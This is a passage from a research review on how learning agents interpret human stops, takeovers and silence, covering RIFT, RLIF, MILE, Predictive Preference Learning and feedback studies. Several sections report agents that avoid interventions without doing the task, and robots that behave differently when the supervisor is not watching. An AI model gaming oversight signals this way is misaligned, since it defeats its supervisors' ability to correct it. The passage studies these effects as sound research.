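*Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (2023) showed that the model is a special case of a broader one, in which the whole history can change how the environment behaves. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) studied the reverse problem, helping a person understand where an agent performs badly so that she can choose better moments to step in. The agent's policy is fixed, and the person can take over for a set number of steps but incurs a penalty for doing so.

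### When avoiding stops isn't enough

The driving agent received a reward for overtaking, but an agent that learns only from stops may avoid all of them without doing anything useful, like the lander described earlier that stayed away from the ground. Pronovost and colleagues therefore treat the absence of stops as normally necessary for good behaviour, but not sufficient.

They start from the set of policies that cause as few stops as possible. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from an expert's, this set contains only the expert's policy. If she stops just one bad action in one state, the set still contains nearly all policies. They measure how informative her stops are by the largest difference in true reward between two policies in the set. They also prove that no rule for picking a policy from the set works for every task, because whichever policy the rule picks, another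 policy in the set is better under some reward function.

The learner therefore needs another source of information, and Pronovost and colleagues use a prior policy, such as one the agent learned by imitating demonstrations. Their method, residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), gives the agent a reward of −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, and subtracts a small penalty for departing from the prior policy. "Residual" means that the agent learns only an adjustment to the prior, without needing the reward function behind it.

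For example, suppose the arm's prior policy takes the straight path with probability 0.8, takes the detour with 0.15 and stays still with 0.05. The supervisor always stops the straight path and never the other two. A learner that only avoids stops has no reason to prefer the detour to staying still. With a very small penalty for departing from the prior, RIFT almost never takes the straight path and keeps the other two in their original proportions, so it takes the detour about 75% of the time. Its preference for delivering the coffee over staying still comes entirely from the prior.

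Pronovost and colleagues tested RIFT in simulation on a lunar lander, a two-legged walker and a running robot called Half Cheetah. The simulated supervisor had access to the best policy for the true reward and stopped any action whose long-run value fell more than a set threshold below that of the best available action. Raising the threshold made stops rarer and less informative. The main baseline was RLIF, a method published in 2024 that learns only to avoid interventions. RIFT did better throughout, most clearly when stops were uninformative and the prior was good. In the Half Cheetah task, RLIF learned to bounce up and down while moving forward slowly.

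They also built a case in which RIFT should fail by training a prior policy only to avoid stops, so that it carried no other information about the task. That policy succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly improved on it.

One of their technical tests is relevant to whether a stop should count as a freeze or as the end of the episode. They set the penalty for a stop to zero but told the learner that each stop ended the episode. The agent still learned to avoid stops, because a stop cut off all the reward that would have followed, and its success rate collapsed. In their main experiments, they stop recording at the intervention but have the learner use its own estimate of the reward still to come, which nobody observed. Tennenholtz and colleagues make the opposite choice, since in their model the lost future reward is the agent's reason to avoid stops.

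### Missed, late and needless stops

Pronovost and colleagues then made the lander's supervisor less dependable. The table gives the share of landings that succeeded under each kind of error:

| Supervisor's errors | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None (two sets of runs) | 0.62 and 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Every stop comes 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| She misses 90% of the moments when she should stop | 0.45 | 0.99 |
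| She misses 99% of those moments | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| A needless stop interrupts about 80% of normal flights | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| A needless stop interrupts about 99% of normal flights | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Missed stops do little harm to RIFT because it averages penalties. If the supervisor misses 90% of the moments when she should stop the agent, a fault still carries an average penalty of 0.1, down from 1.

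Needless stops do more damage because they also leave the rest of the flight unobserved. Pronovost and colleagues write that RIFT still improves significantly on RLIF at extreme levels of this error, but at the highest level the two methods' success rates are almost the same and their margins of error overlap widely.

Averaging works here because the simulated supervisor is equally likely to miss any fault. If the supervisor never notices one kind of fault, the learner gets no penalty for it. In another test, the supervisor reacted only to the lander's horizontal movement. RIFT usually landed but sometimes crashed into the ground, which these stops did nothing to prevent.

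Finally, they made the supervisor stop descents at some of the speeds the expert used and, in the most extreme version, at all of them. The lander could then no longer copy the expert without being stopped. RLIF again stayed away from the ground, while RIFT learned to approach more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy. It sometimes circled back for a second attempt if the first landing failed. This worked because the lander could still land at speeds the supervisor allowed. If she had also stopped every slow approach, the lander could have avoided stops only by not landing.

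The agents also trained for 2.5 million steps, far more than a person could supervise. At ten steps a second, watching every step would take nearly three days without a break.

### Supervisors who stop for the assumed reason

In most of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, in Poletti and colleagues' training experiment and in the coin task, the supervisor follows the same formula that the learner uses to interpret her. Success therefore shows that the learning procedure works, but not that its assumption about why people stop is correct. A learner that takes stops as signs of danger ahead and one that takes them as reactions to past faults can each succeed with a supervisor who fits its assumption. But the two would draw very different conclusions from the same person stopping the arm after step six, and neither simulation could show which was right.

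Some of the experiments break the match, with short-sighted supervisors, wrong assumptions about memory, or late and needless stops, but the researchers still chose the error and knew its size. None of the four papers reports results for a supervisor who stops the agent because she wrongly expects it to take a certain path, the mistake that reversed the inference in the detour example. The papers also don't simulate a supervisor who watches less closely as the agent improves. Either would be fairly simple to add.

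The human data don't fill this gap. Nobody in these studies stopped an agent while it was learning. Poletti and colleagues' volunteers judged recordings, and their answers weren't used for training. Tennenholtz and colleagues' five supervisors supplied stops for training, but they were told to react to "continual discomfort", which already directed them towards faults that build up over time. Pronovost and colleagues used no human subjects because it is difficult to control precisely when people intervene, and that will be just as difficult when someone supervises a real robot.

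## Learning systems that use takeovers and silence together

When a supervisor takes over instead of pressing a stop button, the learner can also learn from her actions. The simplest approach, used by the 2019 robot-learning method HG-DAgger, is to copy those actions and discard everything the agent did by itself. Four later methods also try to learn from the timing of the takeover, but they treat the silence before it very differently.

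*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) labels silent steps as good enough, except for the last few before a takeover. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) penalises the step before a takeover and gives all other steps a reward of zero. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık) predicts at each step whether the supervisor will take over, and learns from both outcomes. *Predictive Preference Learning* (Cai and colleagues) applies each takeover to states that the agent was about to reach.

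| Method | An uninterrupted step | A takeover | The continuation nobody saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | good enough, unless a takeover follows soon after | the steps just before it were bad, and her actions were the best available | bad, but not described any further |
| RLIF | reward of 0 | reward of −1 for the step before it | ignored, so a scratch and a wreck cost the same |
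| MILE | her own action would not have been enough better to justify the effort | her own action looked much better than what she expected | a learned guess at what she expected the robot to do next |
| Predictive Preference Learning | not used for training | her action was better than the agent's | the agent repeats its action, and her correction stays right for several steps |

### Expert Intervention Learning: silence means good enough

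Spencer and colleagues assume that the supervisor considers some state-action pairs good enough. While the agent stays within these, she does nothing, even if she would have acted differently. As soon as it leaves them, she takes over and brings it back.

The learner gives each action *a* in each state *s* a cost Q(*s*, *a*) and always picks the cheapest action. A threshold *B* separates acceptable costs from unacceptable ones. The supervisor's behaviour then gives three kinds of constraint:

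- On silent steps, Q(*s*, *a*) ≤ *B*.
- On the last few steps before a takeover, Q(*s*, *a*) > *B*.
- On steps she controls, her action costs less than any other action in that state.

The loss adds up how far the learner's costs violate these constraints. A silent step contributes max(0, Q − *B*), and a bad step contributes max(0, *B* − Q). A step under her control contributes max(0, Q(*s*, her action) − Q(*s*, *a*′)) for every other action *a*′, multiplied by a weight. Spencer and colleagues set this weight to 1 and *B* to 0.

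Suppose the robot arm can move the mug straight on or sideways, and the learner currently gives "straight on" a cost of −1 and "sideways" a cost of −0.5 everywhere. The supervisor takes over after step four and moves the mug sideways, and the learner labels the last two silent steps as bad. Steps one and two add nothing to the total, because −1 is already below the threshold. Steps three and four add 1 each. Her first sideways move adds 0.5, because the learner still gives going straight a lower cost. To reduce the total of 2.5, the learner has to raise the cost of going straight near the laptop while keeping it low at the start of the path.

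Blaming steps three and four can make sense even though the mug had not yet reached the laptop. Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a small car that planned 15 steps ahead, and they labelled the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad. Each action was scored by where the car would be over the next 15 steps, so an action could be bad because of an obstacle the car had not yet reached.

The procedure provably gets close to the lowest achievable loss, even if the only feedback is an emergency stop. However, a learner can have zero loss without learning anything, by giving every action a cost of exactly *B*. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the supervisor will rarely have to step in.

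They also show why copying takeovers may not be enough. In their example, an agent can turn left or right at the start. If it turns left, the supervisor takes over and turns left again. An agent that always turns left matches everything she demonstrated, but it forces her to take over every time. The learner needs the steps before the takeover to learn that it should turn right at the start.

The simulated supervisor scored the car's actions with hand-tuned costs and took over whenever an action's cost exceeded her threshold. In a hallway and on a right turn, Expert Intervention Learning matched her choices more closely than HG-DAgger did with the same amount of data. A very low threshold led her to give more corrections than the car needed, and a very high one led her to take over too rarely for the car to learn.

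On a real car, one-tenth of full size, the results were less one-sided. A single human supervisor, instructed to intervene as consistently as possible, trained it to make a right turn:

| Method | Human-controlled steps before the car reliably avoided collisions | All steps before that point | Jerkiness of steering after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
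| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Expert Intervention Learning took twice as many steps as HG-DAgger to learn to avoid collisions, but its final steering was much smoother. A plausible reason, according to Spencer and colleagues, is that HG-DAgger trained mostly on abrupt recoveries, whereas the silent steps gave Expert Intervention Learning examples of ordinary driving.

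In *Learning from Interventions*, an earlier version of the work, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues acknowledged that supervision still requires alertness and planned a user study with less consistent experts. In the 2021 version, they instead simulated an inconsistent supervisor in a car-racing game. This supervisor often scored similar-looking situations very differently, so some bad states received "good enough" labels and some good states received "bad" ones. Both Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

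### RLIF: a takeover is a penalty

Luo and colleagues begin by observing that it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car that copies her will learn to slam on the brakes, when it would do better to learn to avoid situations where she has to intervene.

RLIF therefore turns the timing of takeovers into a reward:

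- −1 for the step immediately before a takeover
- 0 for every other step, including those under the supervisor's control.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the behaviour with the highest total reward, counting each later step slightly less. If the supervisor takes over after step four of the mug's path and each step counts 0.99 times as much as the last, the straight path is worth −0.97 at the first step. A detour that begins at step two and never prompts a takeover is worth 0, so the learner comes to prefer it, along with any other path she leaves alone. Her silence earns no reward, but the learner can use it to tell which paths avoid the penalty.

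The penalty can fall on a move she didn't object to. Here it falls on step four, which a detour that turns off later would also need. The learner needs an example of such a detour succeeding before it can identify step four as harmless.

The method relies on takeovers being more likely when the agent is doing badly. To simulate this, Luo and colleagues gave the supervisor a way of acting and a separate way of judging actions. Her chance of intervening depended on the gap in value between her action and the agent's:

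P(takeover) = 0.95 if value of her action > value of the agent's action + δ, and 0.05 otherwise

Here δ is her threshold, and the values come from her judgment, which may be much better than her skill. If she thinks that guiding the mug round the laptop is worth 1 and going straight is worth −4, the gap is 5. With δ = 1, she takes over with probability 0.95. Under this model a takeover and a silent step are equally strong evidence. Each favours one side of the threshold over the other by 19 to 1, because she makes the wrong decision 5% of the time in either direction. (In practice they used a relative threshold, under which she took over if 97% of the value of her action was still more than the value of the agent's.)

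They tested the method on a simulated robot hand that turned a pen and on two simulated walking or hopping robots. It did particularly well with supervisors who were bad at the task themselves:

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, takeovers based on the value gap | RLIF, takeovers at random moments | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
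| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

For the walker and hopper, 100 is the score of a good reference policy. The pen scores are success rates in per cent.

However, these weak supervisors had excellent judgment. When Luo and colleagues gave the walker's weakest supervisor a worse way of judging actions, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 67, and with the worst one it fell to 34. The robots therefore surpassed their supervisors' skill by learning from good judgments about when to take over. Real people may often be better judges than performers, but Luo and colleagues built this assumption into the simulation instead of testing it.

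Luo and colleagues write that RLIF consistently beat both DAgger methods, but their table has one exception, where HG-DAgger with random takeovers scored 113 and RLIF scored 109 with the strongest walker supervisor. They also argue that RLIF is at least as good in theory as DAgger, an older method in which an expert labels the states the agent visits. Their argument compares upper bounds on the two methods' errors, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

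They then replaced the simulated supervisor with a human operator, who took over a real robot arm by touching a 3D mouse. The arm had to use camera images to fit a peg into a matching hole with a 1.5 mm tolerance. Training started with five imperfect demonstrations. After six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets and computation, the arm succeeded in all 20 test trials. In a second task, unfolding a cloth, it succeeded in 95% of trials after seven rounds. So a real person's timing can be informative enough for this method to work, at least when she closely watches attempts that last no more than five seconds each.

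### MILE: predicting whether she will step in

In MILE, the probability of a takeover depends on how much better the supervisor's own action is than the one she expects from the robot, minus the effort of taking over. The learner doesn't know the values of these actions, so Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the supervisor chooses her own actions by the Boltzmann rule. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference between her log probabilities of choosing them.

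The learner trains two neural networks. One estimates what she would do, and also becomes the robot's new policy. The other, the mental model, estimates what she expects the robot to do. Together they give a predicted probability of a takeover, *p*, for every step. The timing loss is

- −ln *p* if she took over
- −ln(1 − *p*) if she stayed silent.

A second loss, weighted equally, trains the policy to make her corrections more probable. Silent steps affect only the timing loss, but they still train the policy because the predicted probability of a takeover depends on the policy.

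Suppose the supervisor is sure that the arm will carry the mug straight across the laptop, and the effort of taking over is 1. The policy network's estimate of how likely she would be to choose the detour herself then gives these predictions:

| Estimated probability that she would choose the detour | Predicted probability of a takeover | Loss after a takeover | Loss after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
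| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.95 | 0.15 |

If the network starts with an estimate of 0.9 that she prefers the detour and she stays silent, the loss is large, and training pushes the estimate down. When the estimate is below 0.5, silence hardly changes the loss. Her silence is therefore good evidence that she doesn't strongly prefer the detour, but almost no evidence about whether she is indifferent or prefers the straight path.

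The learner can also account for the silence by changing its mental model. If she expected the detour, the predicted probability of a takeover is only 0.14 even when the policy network's estimate is 0.9. The learner can therefore infer from a silent crossing either that she doesn't mind the straight path or that she never expected the arm to take it. To help with this in their real-robot experiments, Korkmaz and Bıyık showed people three runs of the robot's initial policy and initialized the mental model with the same runs. They acknowledge that the method assumes an accurate mental model. The method also considers only the current state, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

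For each task, they choose by hand both the effort of intervening and how gradually the probability of a takeover rises. With their settings for the real robot, 70 and 100, the formula predicts a takeover with probability 0.24 even when the robot's expected action is exactly as good as the person's. A learner with these settings would draw only weak conclusions from a silent step.

The simulation experiments tested MILE on a lunar lander and three robot-arm tasks. The simulated supervisor was an expert policy that decided when to take over using MILE's own model, and it did so on fewer than 30% of steps. After 15 training episodes, MILE was the best method or tied for best on every task. The other methods included RLIF, HG-DAgger, Intervention Weighted Regression and Sirius. The last two copy both the supervisor's corrections and the robot's actions from silent steps, with different weights.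 In a longer experiment on two of the tasks, MILE matched the success rate of its expert supervisor within 10 episodes and then exceeded it.

On a real robot arm, a person trained MILE to put an eight-sided block through the correct hole in a box. The initial policy, trained on 120 human demonstrations, couldn't complete the task. After four rounds with three runs each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the other imitation methods improved little. The comparison excluded RLIF because it had done worse in the simulations.

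In the most direct test of the intervention model, ten people supervised this robot and took over whenever they wanted, which was about 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted their takeovers better than a rule that always predicted silence, and better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds to recognise takeovers directly. This is evidence that the model describes when people intervene, but it doesn't show that participants made the model's comparison when they stayed silent, since other reasons for staying silent could produce similar timing.

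### Predictive Preference Learning: one takeover, several future steps

Cai and colleagues apply each takeover to the current state and to the next *L* states they predict for the agent, assuming it would have kept repeating its current action. The supervisor acted only in the current state, so the preferences recorded for the predicted states are guesses.

For each recorded preference, the loss is

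−ln σ(0.1 × [ln π(her action) − ln π(the agent's action)])

where π is the probability that the policy gives an action in that state, and σ is the logistic curve. A second loss, −ln π(her action), trains the policy to copy her in the states where she actually acted. The method makes no use of uninterrupted steps, so silence neither raises nor lowers the probability of any action.

In the mug example, the supervisor moves the arm sideways after step four, and the prediction carries the mug straight on. If the policy gives "straight on" a probability of 0.9 and "sideways" 0.1, each preference has a loss of 0.81. Reversing the probabilities lowers this to 0.59. The choice of *L* determines where the learner applies the preference:

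| *L* | States that receive the preference | Above the laptop | Past the laptop, where moving sideways is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

A theorem by Cai and colleagues describes the same trade-off. For a small enough scaling constant, the gap in performance between the human and the agent is at most of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε is how much worse the agent's preference loss is than the human's would be. The coverage error, δ_dist, measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those the agent visits. The label error, δ_pref, measures how much the recorded pairs of actions differ from those the human and the agent would have chosen in those states. Increasing *L* should lower the coverage error and raise the label error.

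The theorem explains the direction of the trade-off but can't be used to choose *L*. With the scaling constant at 0.1, as in their experiments, and all other errors at zero, the full inequality allows the largest possible gap once δ_pref reaches about 0.07. They found a good value of *L* by trial. In simulated driving, the success rate rose as *L* increased from 2 to 4 and eventually fell as *L* increased further.

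The method also shows the supervisor the predicted path. This partly solves the problem of not knowing which continuation she had in mind, since she can see the one the method will use. But the display shows where the agent would go if it kept repeating its current action, so an agent that was about to turn away could appear to be heading for a collision, and she might take over unnecessarily.

Five people supervised agents in a driving simulator, and neural networks replaced them in further experiments on driving, table wiping and fitting a ring over a peg. All the tasks were simulated. Among the methods they compared was Proxy Value Propagation, which learns to make takeovers less frequent. The success rates were:

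| Task and supervisor | Predictive Preference Learning | Proxy Value Propagation | Intervention Weighted Regression | Expert Intervention Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, people | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Driving, neural network | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Table wiping, neural network | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Ring on peg, neural network | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Every interactive method trained for 10,000 steps with human supervisors. People controlled the car for 29% of those steps under Predictive Preference Learning and 69% under Expert Intervention Learning. The neural network supervisors were imperfect, and the one for the ring task succeeded only 60% of the time by itself.

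Cai and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed, using the neural network driver. The full method succeeded in 81% of test drives. Without the preferences, it only copied her real corrections and succeeded in 42%. When it copied her action in the predicted states without contrasting it with the agent's, it succeeded in 36%. It seems safer to infer only that her action would have been better than the agent's in those states, not that it would have been right.

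### Whether silence made the difference

The comparison between Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger comes closest to testing the effect of silence. Spencer and colleagues describe HG-DAgger as their own method without the implicit feedback. That feedback includes both the "good enough" labels on silent steps and the "bad" labels just before takeovers, so either kind of label could explain Expert Intervention Learning's better results in simulation. The silent steps probably contributed to its smoother steering on the real car, but nobody tested the two kinds of label separately.

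RLIF's results show more clearly that the timing of takeovers can carry information. The same algorithm scored much higher when the simulated supervisor took over when the learner was doing badly than when it took over at random. The average scores across supervisors of different skill were 78 versus 35 for the pen, 104 versus 67 for the walker, and 109 versus 91 for the hopper. RLIF's advantage over HG-DAgger is harder to attribute to timing, because RLIF also replaces imitation with reinforcement learning.

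MILE's simulations usefully compare a model of silence with methods that copy the robot's actions during the supervisor's silence, but they favour MILE because the supervisor followed MILE's formula. The real-robot result doesn't have this problem, but it comes from one task and one operator.

The success of Predictive Preference Learning is evidence that a method can do very well without using silence. Expert Intervention Learning, which did use silence, had the lowest success rate of the four methods in three of the four comparisons above. Its poor driving results don't show that silence is useless, because the original version learned only five weights on hand-made features, while the driving agent had 259 inputs. Cai and colleagues didn't compare their method with MILE, which models silence in the most detail.

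### When the supervisor looks away

None of the four papers tests a supervisor who stops paying attention for a while, though such a lapse would affect their methods differently. Suppose the supervisor wants the arm to avoid the laptop but watches only 30% of the runs. She usually takes over after step four in the runs she watches, and in the rest the arm carries the mug over the laptop.

| Method | What it would learn from these runs |
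|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | the steps before the laptop mostly get "good enough" labels, and the crossing itself gets no others |
| RLIF | the straight path has an average penalty of about 0.3 instead of 1, so an uninterrupted detour is still better |
| MILE | if she would choose the detour with probability 0.9, the timing loss alone would put this at about 0.61 |
| Predictive Preference Learning | the same lesson as from a fully attentive supervisor, but from fewer examples |

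Expert Intervention Learning always labels the crossing "good enough" because it happens only when she isn't watching. The detours she demonstrates would partly counteract these labels and would also help MILE.

Of the four papers, RLIF comes closest to testing inattention. In its simulations, the supervisor failed to react to 5% of bad actions. These lapses were independent from one step to the next, so if the agent kept behaving badly, she would almost certainly take over within a step or two. A person who leaves the room, by contrast, misses everything until she comes back.

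The lax supervisor in Spencer and colleagues' simulations was always watching but had a high threshold for intervening. The human supervisors knew their job was to watch, and none of the four papers reports measuring their attention. A complete training session in Cai and colleagues' driving study took about 12 minutes, which may have been too short for attention to wander far.

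## Studies of what people mean when they do nothing

Most learning systems that use silence fix its meaning in advance. Expert Intervention Learning, for example, labels most silent steps "good enough". The accuracy of that label depends on the person who stayed silent. A few studies have measured what people mean by doing nothing or tried to change what they mean by it.

### Trainers who mostly reward and trainers who mostly punish

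Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish bad behaviour. A dog used to this can take a missing treat to mean it did something wrong. If a trainer only scolds, the absence of scolding means the dog did the right thing. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied whether people who train software agents differ in the same way.

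Their participants trained a cartoon dog to chase away rats, which appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen. After each move they could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The first two studies used volunteers, some of them from online dog-training groups, and 105 people completed at least one session. Later studies used paid online workers and sometimes replaced the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow. Loftin and colleagues sorted the sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct moves and more than half of the incorrect ones:

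| Strategy | After a correct move | After an incorrect move | Volunteer sessions | Paid sessions (first three studies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | usually rewards | usually punishes | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | usually rewards | usually silent | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | usually silent | usually punishes | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | usually silent | usually silent | 3 | 10 |

Silence therefore tended to mean "wrong" in 125 of the volunteer sessions and "right" in six. The paid workers responded to almost everything, so their silences were rarer and harder to interpret. In the first volunteer study, people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to be reward-focused. The agent's appearance made no significant difference. When the dog yelped at each punishment, 24% of the paid sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% without the yelp, but the difference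 wasn't significant.

A supervisor with only a stop button can't choose between these strategies, because she can object but can't praise. That makes it more reasonable to interpret her silence as acceptance. Having only a stop button also requires her to supervise in a way that very few of these volunteers chose when they had both buttons.

### Working out which kind of trainer it is

Loftin and colleagues model a trainer with three numbers. She misjudges a move with probability ε. If she thinks the move was right, she stays silent with probability μ₊, and if she thinks it was wrong, with probability μ₋. The chance of silence is then

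- (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ if the move was right
- εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ if it was wrong.

Suppose two people train the robot arm. Ana mostly rewards (μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9) and Ben mostly punishes (μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.1). Both misjudge 5% of moves. If the arm is right to carry the mug across the laptop, Ana stays silent with probability 0.14 and Ben with probability 0.86. If it is wrong to do so, these probabilities swap. Ana's silence therefore favours "wrong" by about 6.1 to 1, and Ben's favours "right" by the same ratio. If the arm has no information about who is on duty and assigns each trainer equal probability, silence has probability 0.5 whether the move is right or wrong, so it gives no information about the move.

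The arm can find out who is on duty by doing something it already knows is right, such as keeping the mug upright. Ana rewards this with probability 0.855 and Ben with probability 0.095, so a reward favours Ana by 9 to 1. Silence favours Ben by 6.1 to 1. The arm can then interpret silence over the laptop with this in mind:

| Response to keeping the mug upright | Probability that Ana is on duty | What silence over the laptop then favours |
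|---|---|---|
| Not yet observed | 50% | neither |
| One reward | 90% | crossing is wrong, 3.7 to 1 |
| One silence | 14% | crossing is right, 3.2 to 1 |
| Two silences | 2.6% | crossing is right, 5.3 to 1 |

Loftin and colleagues' learner does this without a fixed list of trainers. It starts from a guess about the correct moves and works out how well every combination of μ₊ and μ₋ would explain the feedback so far. It then revises its guess and repeats the process until the guess stops changing. In each situation, it picks the move with the highest value of

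rewards − punishments + *k* × silences,

where *k* depends on what it has inferred about the trainer. For Ana *k* would be about −0.62, so one of her silences counts a little over half as much as a punishment. For Ben it would be +0.62. For a trainer who is equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong moves, *k* is zero, and the learner ignores silence.

In the second volunteer study, Loftin and colleagues compared this learner with a version that always ignored silence. The dog learned all 12 correct moves in 50% of sessions when the learner inferred the trainer's strategy and in 23% when it ignored silence. About three-quarters of the sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, which made many of the silences informative. The gain would presumably be smaller with trainers like the paid workers.

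In the first study, the version that ignored silence learned all the moves in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two methods that treated feedback as a numerical reward. That advantage came from how the learner interpreted the buttons people pressed, so it has little to do with silence, even though it looks more impressive than the later result.

Simulated trainers show what happens when the learner gets the strategy wrong. In a 15-by-15 grid, the learner had to identify which of 192 possible behaviours the trainer wanted. The table gives the average number of steps it needed:

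| Simulated trainer | Learner infers the strategy | Ignores silence | Assumes silence means "wrong" | Assumes silence means "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | usually failed | 51 |

The learner took longer to learn when it ignored silence, but it usually failed to learn the behaviour at all when it took silence to mean the opposite of what the trainer intended. When the learner inferred the trainer's strategy correctly, a punishment-focused trainer had to press a button only about 15 times, compared with 54 for a reward-focused one. Someone who only punishes has less to do as the learner improves. However, these trainers followed the formula the learner assumed and never changed strategy.

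Real trainers sometimes change strategy. In the first volunteer study, about 15% of sessions changed category between the first and second half, most often from reward-focused to balanced. One participant began by rewarding every correct move and ignoring mistakes, then rewarded correct moves only at random once the dog had improved. Early in that session, silence meant the dog had made a mistake. Later, silence could also follow a correct move, so a learner that had settled on the first meaning would start to doubt moves it had already learned.

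### Telling people what their silence will mean

A designer can tell people what their silence will be taken to mean, instead of inferring its meaning. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 volunteers to judge recorded games of Pac-Man by pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each action to give them time to respond, but they still stayed silent about 30% of the time.

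Cederborg and colleagues first had all 26 participants judge two videos with no instruction about silence. They then told 13 of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups judged the same videos again, mirrored so that participants wouldn't recognise them. This let the researchers compare judgments of the same moves under different instructions.

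The learner combined these judgments with its own experience of the game, using a method called policy shaping. If an action has received *d* more approvals than criticisms, the method gives it a probability of

0.7^*d* / (0.7^*d* + 0.3^*d*)

of being good. The 0.7 is an assumption that people judge correctly 70% of the time. The learner multiplies this probability by the one it has worked out from playing, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 across the available actions.

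Under the formula, how a learner interprets silence can matter a lot. If an action receives three silences and no other feedback, a learner that ignores silence leaves the action's probability at 50%. A learner that counts each silence as approval raises it to 93%, and one that counts each as criticism lowers it to 7%.

Cederborg and colleagues measured the quality of each set of judgments by the average score of an agent that used them while it learned over 1,000 games:

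| Source of the judgments | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People without instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence was approval made their judgments less useful on both boards, while telling them that it was criticism hardly changed the scores. The wording of the instructions may explain this. The "no mistake" group could stay silent when Pac-Man played reasonably well and was asked to press "correct" only when sure that Pac-Man had taken the best action, so they may have held back approvals that would have helped. Cederborg and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of the data depended on both the instructions and how the learner interpreted the data.

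The difference between the two instructed groups is less certain than the small margins of error suggest. Those margins treat each teacher's 30 learning runs as separate samples, although all 30 used the same person's judgments. Another 13 teachers might have produced quite different averages. Practice or tiredness could also have affected the second round, although both groups went through the same sequence.

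The simulated teacher's silence meant that it had never encountered the move while learning to play. It had learned only one way of winning, so it also gave negative feedback on good moves that belonged to other winning strategies, which may be why people did better. A human supervisor may likewise have no opinion when an agent does something unfamiliar, even if she is watching closely and has plenty of time.

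### When the teacher isn't watching

The people in these studies were there to give feedback, and the tasks lasted minutes. A robot that works in someone's home for months will often run with nobody watching. Loftin and colleagues' model can partly allow for this. If Ana watches 30% of the time, her silence favours "wrong" by 1.3 to 1 instead of 6.1 to 1. But the model treats every step separately, so it can't represent someone who leaves for an hour.

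Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, point out that interactive learning typically assumes continuous supervision, which is unlikely in long deployments. Their method extends policy shaping by changing what the robot does when the person looks away. According to Sarraf and Short (2024), in *Information Transfer of Actions in Unexplored States using Policy Shaping*, the unwatched robot may use only actions that have already received positive feedback from a human.

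Suppose the supervisor has praised the robot arm for taking the detour and has never commented on the straight path. While she is at the table, the arm may try the straight path and see how she responds. When she leaves, it goes back to the detour, so nobody can mistake her absence for approval of the straight path. This avoids much of the problem of interpreting silence when no one is watching, though the arm still has to interpret the silence of someone who is watching.

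The robot also has to tell whether she is watching. If it wrongly thinks she has left, it only misses a chance to learn, but if it wrongly thinks she is there, it may try something new with nobody ready to stop it and then count the lack of an objection as evidence. A cautious designer would therefore require fairly strong signs of attention before allowing the robot to explore.

The robot may also reach a situation in which nobody has praised any of its actions. Sarraf and Short propose two algorithms that look for actions similar to ones a person approved elsewhere. For example, the arm might go around a tablet because she praised it for going around a laptop. This lets the robot keep working, but it applies her approval to a case she never saw, and with a poor measure of similarity it could do something she would have stopped. In *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, by Kessler Faulkner,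 Gutierrez and colleagues, the robot can instead ask a busy teacher for feedback, but it tries not to interrupt too often. An answer removes some of the ambiguity but takes the teacher's time.

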